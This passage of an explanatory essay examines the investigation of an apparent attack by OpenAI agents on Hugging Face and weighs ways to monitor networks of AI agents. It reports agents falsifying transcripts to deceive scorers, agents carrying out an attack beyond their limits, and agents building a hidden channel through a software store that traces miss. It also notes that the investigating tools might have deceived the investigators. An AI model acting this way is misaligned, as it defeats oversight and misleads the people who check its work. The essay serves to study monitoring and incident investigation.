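The agents falsified some of the records to deceive the scorer, making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would be harder to find. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs. Even so, an investigator should not rely on an agent's log if the agent could access the program that writes it.

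The three investigators could not read everything in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied on AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing, or about $300 per transcript. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

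The tools used by Wijk and colleagues also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that the tools had deliberately deceived them. A model from another company might have reduced that risk, but someone would still have had to check its work.

OpenAI has tested a different kind of monitor, in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. OpenAI offers this system to customers but had not used it in the test. It reports that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because OpenAI did the checking itself after the event and its report does not include a false-alarm rate. A reviewer that looks at one agent at a time could also miss a plan whose separate steps all seem harmless.

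### Many owners would make this harder

OpenAI owned all the attacking agents and ran the computers they started from, the software store and the main message board. It could collect the transcripts, hand them over and shut the models down. Hugging Face, a second owner, answered OpenAI's questions the same day.

If 1,200 different people had owned the agents, no single owner could have handed over all 1,300 transcripts. Investigators would have had to find and ask each owner, including some in other countries. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In a dispute like that, the companies would have been unlikely to compare login details within a day.

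A trace would not have solved the problem either, because it follows messages through the channels designers built for them, and these agents made their own channel out of a store meant for software. When one agent read another's note and acted on it, no trace identifier would have passed between them. Monitoring also has to detect unexpected uses of shared storage, which requires a baseline of ordinary use.

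### Privacy and trade secrets

The records that would explain the sedative case include a pet's medical history and its owner's address. A complete trace would show which clinics send their difficult cases to which specialists, and a rival would pay for that information. An organisation that collected all the traces would know more about the network than any participant does. *Visibility into AI Agents* treats effects on privacy and on the concentration of power as matters to weigh against the benefits.

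A monitor could collect message totals instead of the messages themselves. If each site reported how many messages it sent to and received from every other site in an hour, the monitor could detect concentrated traffic and new links. It could also compare the reports from both sides of each connection. If the clinic reports sending 1,000 messages to the university and the university reports receiving 600, either some messages were lost or one of the reports is wrong.

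Sites can add up their traffic without revealing their own figures. Suppose the clinic sent 40 messages, the university 25 and the pharmacy 15. The clinic adds a secret random number, 613, to its figure and passes 653 to the university. The university adds 25 and passes 678 to the pharmacy, which adds 15 and returns 693 to the clinic. The clinic subtracts 613 and announces the total, 80. None of the three learns another's figure, unless two of them share their figures to work out the third's.

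A monitor can use totals to detect a flood of messages, but not the sedative case, in which a single message passed along each connection. Small totals can also reveal private information. If a clinic sends one message to a cancer specialist, a neighbour who sees a total of 1 may be able to guess whose dog is ill. A monitor could leave out all totals below ten, but it would then miss slow activity spread thinly over many sites.

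Another reply is to let a trusted third party see the details. The Hugging Face investigation shows that this can work. OpenAI let outsiders read unredacted transcripts on its premises, and in return it could remove confidential information from what they published. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they point out.

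But OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and the written terms went back only to 26 June, a month after staff had first seen a message board. Their remit didn't include how OpenAI detected and handled the incident. Investigators who need a company's invitation can't be fully independent of that company. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

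According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. With independent sites, somebody would first have to make sure the logs were preserved until an investigator arrived. Each site could keep its own logs and send a third party only a daily digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing about the contents, but if anyone later changed the logs, they would no longer match it.

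This would stop an owner from altering past logs, with little loss of privacy, but a site could still write false logs or refuse to open them. A market could require its members to open their logs, and a law could require it after serious harm. If neither could reach a site, investigators would have only what its neighbours had logged.
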